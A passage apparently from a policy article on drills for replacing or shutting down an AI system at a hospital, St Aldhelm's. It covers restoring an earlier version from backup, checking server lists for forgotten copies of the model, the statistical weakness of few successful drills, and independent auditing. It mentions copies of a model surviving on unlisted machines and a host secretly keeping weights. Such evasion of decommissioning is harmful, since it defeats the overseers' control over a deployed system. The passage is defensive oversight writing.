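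The staff should then try to restart version 3 from the previous night's backup. They should also compare the developer's list of servers with the hospital's equipment records, because a drill can't detect a copy on a machine that nobody included. The results should show how long doctors waited for a replacement, how many urgent summaries they went without, and how long it took to restore normal service.

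A few successful drills are weak evidence of reliability. After 12 successful quarterly drills in a row, or three years' worth, the true failure rate could still be as high as 22%, at 95% confidence. A developer could learn more by combining results from many hospitals with the same system, though a shared fault could make them all fail together. The results also come from hospitals that agreed to the test, so they don't measure how often a host would succeed in secretly keeping the weights.

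The people who judge the drill should not depend on the developer for future work. Rif Saurous of the auditing nonprofit METR told a California Senate hearing that auditors feel "soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with AI companies. California's experts suggest that state officials could assign auditors to evaluations instead of letting companies hire them. For St Aldhelm's, the hospital and the developer could choose an auditor together and pay in advance for several years of drills.
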